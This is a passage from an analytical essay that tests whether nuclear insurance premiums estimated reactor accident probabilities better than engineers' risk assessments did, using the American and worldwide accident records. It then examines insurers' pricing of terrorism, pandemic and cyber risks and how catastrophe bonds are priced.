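0.4 × $0.8 million ÷ $35 million ≈ 0.9% per reactor-year, or about 1 in 110

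A serious accident here means an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the legal term for a substantial release of radiation that does substantial harm to the public. Five people in hospital within a month, or $5 million of total damage, would meet the test for harm. Dubin and Rothwell noted that 0.9% was at least thirty times the NRC's estimate at the time, 0.03% for a core melt. They concluded that either nuclear insurance was extremely expensive to administer, or insurers thought reactors were much more dangerous than regulators did, or both.

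At 0.9%, a hundred reactors would average nearly one such accident a year, and it is hard to believe that any insurer expected that. The result depends heavily on the assumed typical claim of $35 million. If a typical claim were $73 million to $92.5 million, as Chernick and colleagues assumed for the same policy, the same premium would imply 0.35% to 0.44%. If every claim reached the policy's $160 million limit, it would imply 0.2%.

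The inferred probability also depends on the year. The average premium for the same amount of cover rose from about $400,000 in 1984 to $800,000 in 1987, which would imply that accidents had become twice as likely in three years. By 2024 the premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, a rate on line of 0.22%. That is less than half the 1987 rate and close to the 1973 rate of 0.26%, although engineers' estimates and the reactors themselves changed a great deal over those fifty years.

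Prices also varied little from one reactor to another. The pool adjusted its premiums for a reactor's size and for the people and property nearby, which affect the damage from an accident more than its probability. After a plant had operated for two years, the pool also applied an "engineering rating factor" based on the plant's radiation exposure, regulatory performance, significant events and containment. This factor could lower the premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%, so the worst-rated plant paid about 1.6 times as much as the best-rated one. In PRAs of individual plants, the estimated chance of a core melt ranged from 0.0002% to 0.1% a year, a factor of 500. Some of that range reflects differences between analysts rather than plants, but if even a tenth of it was real, the pool was charging its safest customers several times too much relative to its most dangerous ones.

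### Expenses, refunds and pricing power

The share of the premium available for claims is the largest known source of error in these estimates. Denenberg assumed 58%, Chernick and colleagues 70%, and Dubin and Rothwell 40%. ANI's actual expenses for property insurance from 1957 to 1979 were $40 million, or 16.5% of the $242 million in premiums. The 30% that the pool allowed for liability "expenses" included 7.5% for catastrophes and 2.5% for profit and contingencies. Some of that money was meant for claims, which could make the implied probabilities too low.

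Refunds can make an accident probability inferred from listed premiums too high. The liability pool held back part of each premium for ten years and returned what it had not needed for claims. In 1983 it refunded 37% of the premiums from 1973, even though the Three Mile Island accident happened within those ten years. An owner who expected a refund was therefore paying less for insurance than the listed premium.

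Horst (2006), in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, shows how much the assumed loading and refund could change the estimate. At a 30% loading, the 1984 premium leaves $280,000 a year for claims. If every accident cost the pool its full $160 million, this would pay for one accident every 571 reactor-years. Less expensive accidents would have to be more frequent to use up the same money, so the lowest probability of any significant accident that fits the premium is 1 in 571, or 0.175%, per reactor-year. With Denenberg's loading of 42% and a 70% refund after ten years, discounted at 7% a year, only about $90,000 is left for claims, and the minimum probability falls to 0.057%, or about 1 in 1,770.

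This minimum rises to 0.112% if the loading is 20%, and falls to 0.011%, or about 1 in 9,000, if the loading is 60%. The lower figure is only about twice the Reactor Safety Study's core-melt probability, and is below the NRC's 1985 estimate. High costs and a generous refund could therefore explain most of the apparent disagreement between insurers and engineers, provided that every accident was very expensive.

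Horst's correction is probably too large, because it assumes that each plant earned its refund through its own record. Dubin and Rothwell describe refunds that depended on losses across the industry, so one bad accident anywhere could wipe them out. Chernick and colleagues calculated that if major claims had a probability of 1 in 500 per reactor-year and ten new reactors started up each year, the industry had only an 8% chance of going ten years without one. At the average ten-year interest rate of 1980, about 11.5%, a refund ten years away was worth only 34 cents on the dollar. Chernick and colleagues found that refunds could reduce the implied probability by a factor of at most 1.5, while 2.5 years of interest on the premiums raised it by a factor of 1.3, so the two effects nearly cancelled.

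The pool was the only seller, which may also have kept prices up. Wood thought this gave insurers ample opportunity to collude, but saw no sign of pressure on individual members, who were free to offer extra cover at the pool's rates. It was also impossible to say what a normal profit was, because nobody knew the expected claims.

It is also unclear how much insurers charged for bearing an unusual risk. Chernick and colleagues assumed that they charged nothing for this beyond the expense loading. In 1980, ANI could lose at most $460 million in a single accident. Foreign reinsurers had taken on half of this, and the rest came to about 4% of a year's profits for the large American insurers in the consultants' sample. Most ANI members' annual reports for 1979 barely mentioned Three Mile Island and gave more space to hurricanes. This shows that the pool could afford to be risk-neutral, but not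 that it was. The underwriters whom Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed charged extra for ambiguity, and few insurable risks were more ambiguous than a reactor accident.

### Damage above the policy limit

None of these prices applies to accidents that cost more than the policy limit, which are the ones that matter most to the public. Wood considered three possible explanations for the insurers' refusal to sell more cover: disaster was nearly certain, the risk was too large to spread, or the existing pools had no way to sell cover worth less than their minimum price. Wood doubted that the third explanation was enough, because insurers had had decades to invent other arrangements and had shown no interest in doing so.

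The near-certainty reading is hard to reconcile with the insurers' behaviour. They raised the liability limit from $60 million in 1957 to $95 million by 1973 and $160 million by 1981, and it is $500 million today. A shortage of capital does not fully explain the old limits either, since in 1981 the same pool was willing to risk $300 million on damage to the plant itself. The Price-Anderson Act probably helped keep the limits low. It capped an owner's liability at $560 million, and the government or other owners would pay most of that, so the owner had little reason to ask for more private cover.

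Some economists have tried to extend the insurers' prices beyond the limit to value the protection that the Act gives reactor owners. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, fitted a curve relating the size of an accident to its probability. They determined the curve's two unknowns from the premium for the first $160 million of cover and an NRC estimate that an accident costing $10 billion had a yearly chance of 0.8 in a million. They estimated that the limit was worth $60 million per reactor-year before Congress raised it to about $7 billion in 1988.

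They had misread the insurance contract. In their calculation, ANI paid only for accidents whose total damage fell between $1 million and $160 million. In fact, it paid the first $160 million of any accident, however large. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), give the correct condition, which in millions of dollars is:

0.28 = expected damage from accidents of 1 to 160 + 160 × probability of a larger accident

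Without the last term, smaller accidents have to account for the whole premium, so the fitted curve overestimates the frequency of both smaller and larger accidents. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that this mistake made the estimated subsidy four to ten times too high. Correcting it lowered the estimate from $60 million to $13.3 million per reactor-year before the 1988 change, and from about $21 million to $2.3 million after it.

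Horst found that both pairs of economists had left a factor out of the formula for their curve. With the factor restored, the estimated subsidy before 1988 was only $33,000, about 1,800 times less than the original estimate from the same premium. Horst also tried a version that allowed for refunds and fixed the overall chance of an accident at 0.057%. That version gave a subsidy of $239,000 if the worst accident cost $10 billion and $5.1 million if it cost $500 billion. The premium does little to determine the estimated subsidy, because the expected damage above the limit depends mostly on the assumed worst case and the shape of the curve.

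Heyes has since disowned the whole approach, including the corrected figures. It assumes that insurers know the true probabilities and set premiums accordingly, so that an economist only has to recover this private knowledge. Heyes thinks that nobody at the insurers knows them, and calls this "symmetric ignorance". Wood's partial answer was that insurers have no secret knowledge but lose money if they guess too low, so their guesses deserve some weight. However, that incentive was weak for reactors. At the 1973 premium, the pool needed 380 reactor-years of income to pay for one full loss, so an insurer who charged far too much or too little might not find out for many years.

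## Both estimates against the reactor accident record

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 gave analysts their first chance to test the two estimates. American commercial reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, and they have since run for more than 4,000 more without damaging another core. Reactors in the Soviet Union and Japan have had far worse accidents. On the American record, the insurers' figures look more accurate for the period up to and including the accident, and the engineers' look more accurate for the years since.

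### Wood's test on Three Mile Island

Wood judged the estimates by how much damage the accident did to the public. Insurers had settled the claims for $25 million. The Reactor Safety Study implied a loss of that size once in 33,000 reactor-years, and the 1973 premiums implied one in 1,060. At a constant rate, the chance of at least one such loss in 500 reactor-years is 1.5% on the study's estimate and 38% on the insurers'. Wood concluded that the accident made the study's estimate implausible and that the insurers had underestimated the risk by a factor of two.

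The final total was larger, at about $71 million for claims and litigation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The larger total puts the accident in the top layer of the 1973 insurance cover, where the premium implied a lower probability. The study's probability also falls, to roughly 1 in 48,000, based on interpolation between the damage figures that Wood took from it.

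Inflation has the opposite effect. Consumer prices rose by about 7.8% a year between 1970 and early 1981, according to Chernick and colleagues, so a $25 million settlement in 1981 was worth about $14.5 million in the 1973 dollars of the premium schedule.

| Loss counted | Study's rate | Chance in 500 reactor-years | Insurers' rate | Chance in 500 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million, as Wood had it | 1 in 33,000 | 1.5% | 1 in 1,060 | 38% |
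| $71 million, the final payout | 1 in 48,000 | 1.0% | 1 in 1,724 | 25% |
| $14.5 million, in 1973 prices | 1 in 22,000 | 2.3% | 1 in 531 | 61% |

The choice of loss makes little difference. In each row, exactly one such accident in 500 reactor-years is 16 to 21 times more probable at the insurers' rate than at the study's. That is substantial evidence for the insurers' rate from a single event, but it would not have convinced someone who initially trusted the engineers a hundred times more than the insurers. The study also allowed that its estimate could be wrong by a factor of five. At the top of that range, a $25 million loss would occur once in 6,600 reactor-years, and the chance of seeing one by 1979 rises to 7%.

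Three Mile Island is much weaker evidence about catastrophes. By the study's ratios, a $25 million accident is 30 times as common as a $1 billion one, so Wood counted Three Mile Island as one-thirtieth of a $1 billion accident. This barely changed the upper limit that the operating record placed on very large losses.

Insurers paid far more for damage to the plant than for claims by the public. ProgramBusiness, an insurance trade site, reports that a pool of insurers paid the plant's operator $300 million under its property policy. The pool had collected only $242 million in premiums from the whole industry between 1957 and 1979, so by its own accounts at that point it had charged too little.

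### American reactors since 1981

Chernick and colleagues count 517 reactor-years of operation by February 1981 for American light-water reactors, the type that nearly all US plants use. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the NRC by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), gives about 3,840 reactor-years, roughly 3,300 more, and still only one accident that damaged a core. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 reactors under the Price-Anderson Act, and eleven more years at about that number bring the total since 1981 to roughly 4,400 reactor-years.

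| Estimate | Rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 4,400 reactor-years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, from 1987 premiums | 0.9% | 40 | Practically zero |
| Chernick and colleagues, from 1981 premiums | 1 in 400 | 11 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Denenberg, from the top layer in 1973 | 1 in 1,724 | 2.6 | 8% |
| NRC estimate from the mid-1980s | 0.03% | 1.3 | 27% |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.2 | 80% |

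The two highest figures don't fit the record even without the extrapolation. Over 3,300 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 400 predicts eight accidents, and the chance of none is 1 in 4,000. Dubin and Rothwell's 0.9% fits even less well than the table suggests, because it refers only to the rarer accidents that seriously harm the public.

Including the years before 1981 gives one accident in about 4,900 reactor-years. The chance of at least one accident in that time is 22% at the Reactor Safety Study's rate, and the chance of at most one is also 22% at the rate from Denenberg's top layer. The whole American record therefore fits the engineers' 1975 figure, which is too low, about as well as it fits the insurers' lowest 1973 figure, which is too high.

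These tests are unfair to the insurers because they assume that the risk stayed the same. A premium covers one year, so the 1981 premiums priced the risk of reactors as they were in 1981, and owners made many changes to equipment and training after Three Mile Island. With no accidents in 4,400 reactor-years, the 95% upper bound on the average rate since 1981 is about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year. A rate of 1 in 400 could therefore have been correct in 1981 if reactors were, on average, about four times safer afterwards.

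Accident counts alone are only weak evidence that the accident rate fell. If the rate had never changed, the single American accident would have had a 10% chance of falling in the first 517 of the 4,900 reactor-years. To measure the improvement, one has to look at near-accidents.

### Precursors and the fall in risk

A precursor is an event that went part of the way to disaster and stopped. NRC analysts take the failures that occurred as given, then use event trees to calculate the chance that the rest of the sequence would have followed. They add up these conditional probabilities for a year and divide the total by the number of reactor-years. For example, ten events in 100 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, give an index of 10 × 0.001 ÷ 100, or 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

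The method yields information every year, whereas core damage is too rare to show a trend. It also picks up initiating events that nobody had thought to include in a PRA, because they appear in the operating record. But it still relies on a model for everything that might have happened after those events.

*Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992) gave the NRC's commissioners the staff's results for 1969 to 1990, except 1982 and 1983. A few very dangerous events dominated the results for the 1970s. The Browns Ferry fire made up 93% of the total for 1975, and a loss of feedwater at the Rancho Seco plant in California made up 86% for 1978. Three Mile Island, which the staff assigned a probability of one, made up nearly all of the total for 1979, although they found 34 precursors that year. No events that severe occurred in the 1980s, but minor precursors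 continued at a fairly steady rate.

The staff credited changes that the NRC had required after Three Mile Island, but acknowledged that they could not prove the connection. Improvements to auxiliary feedwater, a backup system that removes heat when the main water supply fails, made it 5 to 100 times more reliable. Owners connected the cooling for pump seals to emergency diesel power, rewrote their emergency procedures and trained operators on simulators. Plants also needed their safety systems less often. By 1990 the average reactor had about 1.6 unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, close to the industry's goal of 1.5.

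Taylor was confident in the downward trend but warned that the absolute level was very uncertain. The analysts had used generic event trees and failure rates for many plants, left out earthquakes, floods and high winds, and until recently had not considered accidents during shutdown.

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues extended the American series in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018) and found that the rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. For 1969 to 1979, they cite an NRC precursor estimate of 0.0023, or about 1 in 430. Their recent values support PRA estimates below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000 for plants with good safety systems and few external hazards.

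The NRC's figure is very close to the insurers' 1 in 400, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Counting one accident at full weight in roughly 400 reactor-years gives 1 in 400, so Three Mile Island could account for nearly all of the NRC's figure. The insurers' figure also depends partly on that accident. Wheatley and colleagues object to giving it full weight because the relief valve that stuck open might have closed. A lower weight would reduce both the estimated risk in the 1970s and the apparent improvement afterwards.

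Even heavily discounted, this improvement exceeds the factor of four needed to reconcile a rate of 1 in 400 in 1981 with the accident-free years since. It does less to reconcile the insurers' later prices with that record, because they did not fall as the risk did. The average liability premium doubled between 1984 and 1987, when the worst precursors had already stopped. If we take 30% off the 2024 premium for loading and assume that every claim uses the full $500 million of cover, the price implies one accident in 650 reactor-years. For 95 reactors, that would mean a $500 million loss about every seven years, but no loss that large has ever occurred.

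PRA models also omit some accident sequences. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's PRA models failed to capture 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Sequences missing from the fault trees are therefore common enough to appear regularly in the operating record, even in a period when the total risk seems to have been low.

### Worldwide accident counts

The worldwide record is about three times as long as the American one and contains more accidents. The worst were at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, where a tsunami led to core damage in three reactors. After Fukushima, several researchers divided the number of accidents by the years of operation.

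In 2011, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, counted eleven reactor accidents, including some at small early reactors such as the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California. A 2012 count based on his data left out five events of doubtful relevance, which reduced the total to six and the rate by half. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, excluded experimental reactors but kept three accidents in which some fuel melted, two in France and one in East Germany.

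| Analysis | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Cochran, 2012 | 6 | 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

Siu and colleagues also cite a 2012 analysis by Kaiser, which counted Fukushima as one accident and estimated about 1 in 5,000. The choice of what to count therefore changes the estimate by a factor of nearly four. Chance adds a similar amount of uncertainty. With five accidents, Wheatley and colleagues' 95% interval runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

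Raju asked a different question: given the accidents so far, how likely is it that the true rate is as low as a PRA claims? The test starts by treating all rates as equally plausible. After n accidents in T reactor-years, Bayes' theorem gives each possible rate λ a probability density proportional to

λⁿ e^(−λT)

The area under this curve below the PRA's figure is the probability that the true rate is at least that low. Raju applied the test to manufacturers' figures for three new designs, which ranged from 1 to 7 core-damage accidents per ten million reactor-years. Even for the highest figure, from the French company Areva, the probability was about 5 in 10²⁴.

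The same calculation gives less extreme results for the estimates from the 1970s and 1980s, but both are still wrong as worldwide averages over the whole period. At 1 in 20,000, the world's reactors should have had 0.8 accidents by the end of 2012. With Raju's eight accidents, the probability that the true average rate was that low is about 1 in 8 million. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a single accident at Fukushima, the probability is still under 1%. At 1 in 400, there should have been 38 accidents, and the probability that the true rate was that high is about 4 in a billion.

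The rate from the top layer of Denenberg's table, 1 in 1,724, is much more accurate. It predicts 8.8 accidents. That premium was for accidents with at least $40 million of damage to the public, and the closest match in Raju's list is the five accidents with large releases of radioactivity. The premium therefore overestimated the rate by a factor of about 1.8. Part of that agreement must be luck, because an American insurer was not pricing Soviet reactors.

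Raju's test is less decisive about new reactors, for which the manufacturers made their claims. To allow for progress, Raju let the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gained experience, and the probability for Areva's reactor rose only to 3 in 10¹⁶. But the model assumed from the start that safety had improved by at most a factor of 50. Areva's figure is about 700 times lower than the observed rate, so the model could reach it only if the earlier reactors had been extraordinarily unlucky. The test therefore gives no reason to reject the view that a new design might be several hundred times safer, though that view would need good evidence.

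### The NRC's reply

In 2013, NRC commissioner George Apostolakis started a project to answer critics who had pointed out that accidents were more frequent than PRAs implied. In the resulting report, Siu and colleagues object that counting accidents worldwide means assuming each one was equally likely to happen at any plant in any year. The estimated core damage frequency for American boiling-water reactors alone ranges from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 12,000. Reactors in other countries differ even more in design, regulation and exposure to earthquakes and floods, and owners have modified many plants in response to earlier accidents.

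To decide whether a plant needs another diesel generator, a regulator must have an estimate for that plant. A worldwide average doesn't help, because it would be the same with or without the generator. Siu and colleagues are right to prefer a PRA for this purpose.

But differences between plants do not justify PRAs that are too low on average, because the expected number of accidents in a fleet is the sum of the rates for all its reactors, whether or not those rates are equal. Siu and colleagues use this sum to estimate that the chance of core damage somewhere in the United States is about 0.5% a year. If every reactor in the world had a PRA, one could add up the estimates and compare the total with the number of accidents.

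The stronger part of the NRC's reply is that most of the accidents happened at reactors that American PRAs never described. Only one of the eight on Raju's list was in the United States. From the American record alone, Siu and colleagues estimate a core damage frequency of about 3 in 10,000, with a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250. The average from recent American PRAs, about 1 in 20,000, is well inside that range. It equals the 1975 figure from the Reactor Safety Study, but Siu and colleagues call the match largely a coincidence because that study did not quantify the contributions of fires and earthquakes.

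Rough regional estimates by Wheatley and colleagues support the distinction. Since Three Mile Island, the rate has been about 1 in 10,000 in both the United States and northern and western Europe. In Eastern Europe it was about five times higher, even without Chernobyl. These differences are approximate because, outside the United States, the researchers had to guess each precursor's conditional probability from its score on an international severity scale.

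Fukushima is harder for defenders of PRA to dismiss as a foreign accident, because the mistake it exposed could occur anywhere. Raju notes that the site had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year and the failures were independent, exactly twelve would fail together about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami disabled twelve at once. The same tsunami led to damage in three cores, so tests that treat them as three independent accidents, including Raju's main test, overstate the strength of the evidence. Siu and colleagues accept that analysts should re-examine their models when accident counts differ greatly from PRA results.

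### Were the insurers more accurate?

Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers priced nuclear accidents well. Trout contrasts their estimate of 1 in 400 with the Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 20,000, and writes that a 1992 study showed that the insurers' estimate was more accurate. Trout uses this and other cases to argue that insurers can price catastrophic risks that they recognise, and proposes requiring AI developers to insure against some of them.

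The 1992 study is Taylor's memorandum, which does not mention insurers. It supports Trout indirectly, by showing that several events at reactors in the 1970s came close to damaging a core. Wood's test and a direct comparison of the two figures give better support. One accident in the 517 reactor-years to February 1981 is 14 times as probable at a rate of 1 in 400 per reactor-year as at 1 in 20,000.

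Every accident-free year since then has reduced that advantage. If T is the number of American reactor-years so far, with one accident among them, the odds in favour of the insurers' figure are

50 × e^(−0.00245T)

The 50 is the ratio of the two rates, and 0.00245 is their difference. The odds were even at about 1,600 reactor-years, a total that American plants passed in the early 1990s, around the time of Taylor's memorandum. At 4,900 reactor-years they are about 3,400 to 1 in favour of the engineers' estimate. This calculation again assumes a constant risk, so it refutes 1 in 400 as a long-run rate but not as an estimate of the risk in 1979.

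The worldwide record does not clearly show which estimate is more accurate. If the true rate were 1 in 2,800, both would be wrong by a factor of seven. Raju's count and both of Cochran's give a higher rate, which favours the insurers' estimate, while Wheatley and colleagues' count and Kaiser's give a lower one, which favours the engineers'.

Trout also points out that nuclear insurance has been profitable, but an insurer can profit by charging too much. Elsewhere, Trout treats a loss ratio below 40% as a sign of overpricing. The American Nuclear Society reports that the nuclear insurance pools paid $151 million in claims over the first 43 years of the Price-Anderson Act. At the average 1987 premium, a hundred reactors would have paid that much in less than two years, before refunds. The evidence is better that insurers could tell safe plants from dangerous ones, since their ratings of individual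 plants correlated with NRC reports and with the industry's own safety index. But those ratings changed premiums only slightly, and they don't show whether the average premium was right.

The two figures also refer to different events, a core melt and an accident costly enough to use up much of a policy. Wood's comparison avoids this problem because both rates are for accidents causing $25 million of damage to the public. Over 4,900 reactor-years, the 1973 premiums imply 4.6 such accidents and the Reactor Safety Study's rate implies 0.15. Three Mile Island remains the only American reactor accident that has led to large liability payments. The chance of at most one such accident is 5% at the insurers' rate, and the chance of at least one is 14% at the study's rate. On the fairest comparison available, the record therefore now fits the engineers' estimate slightly better than the insurers'.

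## Terrorism, pandemics and catastrophe bonds

Trout's claim that insurers can price catastrophic risks they recognise also rests on their record with terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that insurers fail badly with risks they have never considered. The evidence fits this rule only loosely, partly because it is hard to tell before a loss which risks an insurer has considered.

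### Terrorism cover at no charge

Before September 2001, insurers typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, which amounts to a premium-implied probability of zero. The attacks of 11 September then cost them $32.5 billion, more than any earlier insured event. Many insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. Trout reports that the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

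The danger to O'Hare can hardly have risen 275-fold, so at least one of the two prices was a bad estimate of the risk. The old one was clearly too low, and the new one may have been too high. Markus Gesmann, who co-founded a research firm that studies the reinsurance industry, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) that after a disaster, other people often think the risk is much higher than insurers do, which allows insurers to charge more. Gesmann also said that when the Russian space station Mir was about to fall into the Pacific, a fast-food chain promised free food to everyone in the United States if the debris hit a floating target, and bought insurance against having to pay. The insurer allegedly thought a hit so unlikely that the probability did not matter, and charged as much as it could.

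Trout classifies catastrophic terrorism as a risk that insurers had not considered, although they already knew about terrorism. Earlier attacks had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, and American insurers had not reacted much. They did not foresee that one attack could cost about a hundred times as much.

Hurricane Andrew is a clearer counterexample, because insurers underestimated the risk despite having a name for it, a long record of storms and an expert's warning. Gesmann's interviewer, Michele Wucker, recalled that they ignored the catastrophe modeller Karen Clark when she warned them of the huge risk of a major hurricane in Florida. Andrew struck in 1992 and cost insurers $15.5 billion, according to the Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018).

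Trout's rule does better with mid-air collisions. Gesmann described how, in the early days of commercial flight, a simple statistical model put the yearly chance of a collision at 14%, although none had happened yet. Between 1955 and 2015 there were 11 collisions that each killed more than 100 people. That rate implies a 17% chance of at least one in a given year, so the estimate was good. But the estimate came from a model, so a premium based on it would not have been a separate judgment.

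### Pandemics and cyberattacks

COVID-19 affected several kinds of insurer at once. Life insurers model epidemics explicitly, and some regulators require them to hold capital against one. Trout finds that they came through COVID-19 fairly well. One pandemic shows that they held enough capital, but it is weak evidence about whether they estimated the probability correctly.

Insurers that sold business-interruption policies, which cover lost income, had heavy losses. Trout attributes these mainly to the insurers' failure to foresee long lockdowns. But many of them believed that their policies excluded pandemics, and lost money because courts disagreed. Medders and Schwarcz (2022), in *Securitizing Pandemic Risk Insurance*, describe these policies as either excluding pandemics explicitly or paying only after physical damage. Insurers that wrote explicit exclusions must have considered pandemics.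 Wucker also recalled that several reinsurers had studied pandemic cover exhaustively a few years earlier and that none had chosen to sell it. Because insurers thought they had excluded the risk, the price of a business-interruption policy contained no estimate of the chance of a pandemic.

Trout's evidence on cyber insurance is mostly loss ratios, or claims paid divided by premiums earned. In 2017 the WannaCry attack caused insured losses of $60 million and NotPetya caused $3 billion. The American cyber insurance industry still had a loss ratio of 32.4% that year, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. Only about 5% of the insurers that write the largest and most complex policies had ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017.

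These figures are weak evidence of accurate pricing, since 32.4% is below the 40% that Trout treats as a sign of overpricing. Part of the NotPetya loss also fell on other kinds of insurance. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion for the attack under its property policies.

No cyberattack has yet been large enough to test how insurers price a catastrophe. Trout cites a 2023 estimate that a 1-in-250-year cyber event in the United States would cause $30 billion in insured losses, ten times those from NotPetya. If that frequency is right, there is a 96% chance of no such event in ten years, so insurers could have left it out of their prices and still reported good loss ratios. Many policies also exclude or limit cover for catastrophic scenarios.

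Cyber loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, when hastily arranged remote work gave criminals new opportunities, and therefore counts it as a failure to foresee a pandemic rather than to price cyber risk. That explanation may be correct, but the claims were for cyberattacks, which cyber insurers had certainly considered. If an unexpected rise in a known risk counts as an unknown risk, the rule can explain any outcome.

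Insurers usually charge more than the expected loss when they sell cover for a catastrophe separately, as they did for reactor accidents. But the price can be zero when a broad policy covers the catastrophe along with many other risks, and it then understates the expected loss by far more than any loading would overstate it.

### How a catastrophe bond works

Catastrophe bonds allow a more precise test because the modelled expected loss and the spread refer to the same event. They appeared in the 1990s, after Hurricane Andrew showed that one storm could exhaust insurers' capital.

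The insurer that wants protection, called the sponsor, sets up a separate company to sell the bonds and hold investors' money as collateral. The sponsor pays this company a premium, which investors receive on top of the interest that the collateral earns. If losses exceed a level called the attachment point, the sponsor starts to take the investors' money, and at the exhaustion point it takes all of it. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) notes that the payout usually rises in a straight line between the two:

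share of principal lost = (loss − attachment point) ÷ (exhaustion point − attachment point)

If a bond attaches at $1 billion and exhausts at $1.5 billion, a loss of $1.2 billion costs investors 40% of their money. The loss that counts is usually the sponsor's own, and bonds of this kind made up 81% of the amount issued in the second quarter of 2026, according to Artemis. Other bonds depend on losses across the whole insurance industry or on a physical measurement such as wind speed.

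A specialist modelling firm estimates investors' expected loss and the yearly probability that they will lose anything. *ILS Losses 2022* (Lane and Beckwith, 2023) gives the example of a bond with an expected loss of 2% and a 3% chance of a loss. Dividing the expected loss by the probability shows that investors would lose an average of two-thirds of their principal if a loss occurred.

One of the riskiest recent bonds is the Class C tranche of Hestia Re, which the American home insurer Kin sponsored in April 2026 to cover storms in the United States. It had a spread of 26% and a modelled expected loss of 13.09%. Someone who invests $1 million collects $260,000 a year above the interest on the collateral and, according to the model, loses an average of $130,900 a year. Investors would roughly break even if their average losses were twice the modelled figure. The price shows that they thought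 the expected loss was below 26%, but not whether they agreed with 13.09%.

### How the multiple moves

Multiples, the ratios of spread to modelled expected loss, have averaged between two and three over long periods. *Catastrophe risk pricing* (Lane and Mahul, 2008) estimated a long-run average of 2.69, or 2.33 after adjusting for the market cycle, and found much higher multiples for American windstorms than for Japanese ones. Investors already hold so much American hurricane risk that another bond covering it would add to a loss they might suffer anyway, whereas a Japanese storm would probably strike in a different year.

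Moody's, in *Insurance linked securities demonstrating resilience through tough times*, puts the peak average multiple at 7.5 in 2001. The multiple then fell, with interruptions such as the years after the 2005 hurricanes, to a low of 1.86 in 2017. Moody's attributes the last part of this decline to a run of years with few losses and to plentiful capital. Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria struck in the autumn of 2017, and bond investors' losses that year were nearly three times what the models had predicted. Investors could not have foreseen the storms, so the losses do not prove that the price was wrong. But the low multiple reflected the recent run of low losses and the supply of capital more than any knowledge about hurricanes.

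Gürtler, Hibbeln and Winkelvos (2016), in *The Impact of the Financial Crisis and Natural Catastrophes on CAT Bonds*, used secondary market prices to study how premiums changed after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Premiums rose, mainly because investors demanded more for each percentage point of modelled expected loss. Katrina may have made them trust the models less, which would be useful information because it would mean they thought the true risk was higher than the published figure. They may also have wanted more compensation for the same risk. The 2008 financial crisis raised premiums too, though it did not make hurricanes more likely.

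Dieckmann (2011) offers an explanation that does not require beliefs about probability to change. In its model, people are used to a certain standard of living and strongly dislike coming close to bare subsistence. The model produces realistic spreads if a catastrophe is an economic shock of 1% to 3%, and it explains why prices for unrelated disasters rise and fall together. A hurricane in Louisiana gives almost no information about the chance of an earthquake in Japan, so a price change that affects both probably doesn't reflect a change in the probability of either.

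Prices follow probability when everyone can see it change. Herrmann and Hibbeln (2021) show that spreads on hurricane bonds peak when the season opens, fall with each week without a storm, and climb again before the next season. The calendar is public, so this shows that investors use known information, but not that they have any information of their own.

### Modelled and realised losses

Lane and Beckwith compared modelled and actual losses on natural-catastrophe bonds from 2001 to 2022, using the expected losses published when each bond was issued. For every $100 of cover, investors collected an average of $6.49 a year in premiums. The models predicted losses of $2.27, and actual losses were $1.57.

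| 2001–2022 | Total |
|---|---|
| Premiums | $21.9 billion |
| Modelled losses | $7.7 billion |
| Actual losses, from prices at the end of 2022 | $5.3 billion |
| Bonds expected to suffer a loss | 71 |
| Bonds that did | 73 |

Treating premiums as expected losses would have overestimated actual losses about fourfold, whereas the models overestimated them by less than 50%. The number of affected bonds was almost exactly as predicted.

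The total for actual losses was uncertain because Hurricane Ian had struck Florida only three months before the end of the period. Market prices implied that holders of the affected bonds would lose 33.7% of their principal, while the modelled figures implied 78.6%. Lane and Beckwith expected prices to fall towards the level the model implied, as they had after the 2017 hurricanes. Even with the model's figure for Ian, total losses since 2001 would have been $6.9 billion, below the modelled total.

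In a follow-up described in Artemis' *Cat bond performance ahead of expectations, as losses continue to lag*, the same consultancy found that cumulative losses instead fell during 2023, to $4.96 billion, as affected bonds recovered their value. Investors had estimated the cost of Ian better than the model-based calculation had, and if anything they had been too pessimistic. The model had been closer after the 2017 storms. In both cases investors were estimating damage from storms that had already happened, which is easier than estimating the chance of a storm.

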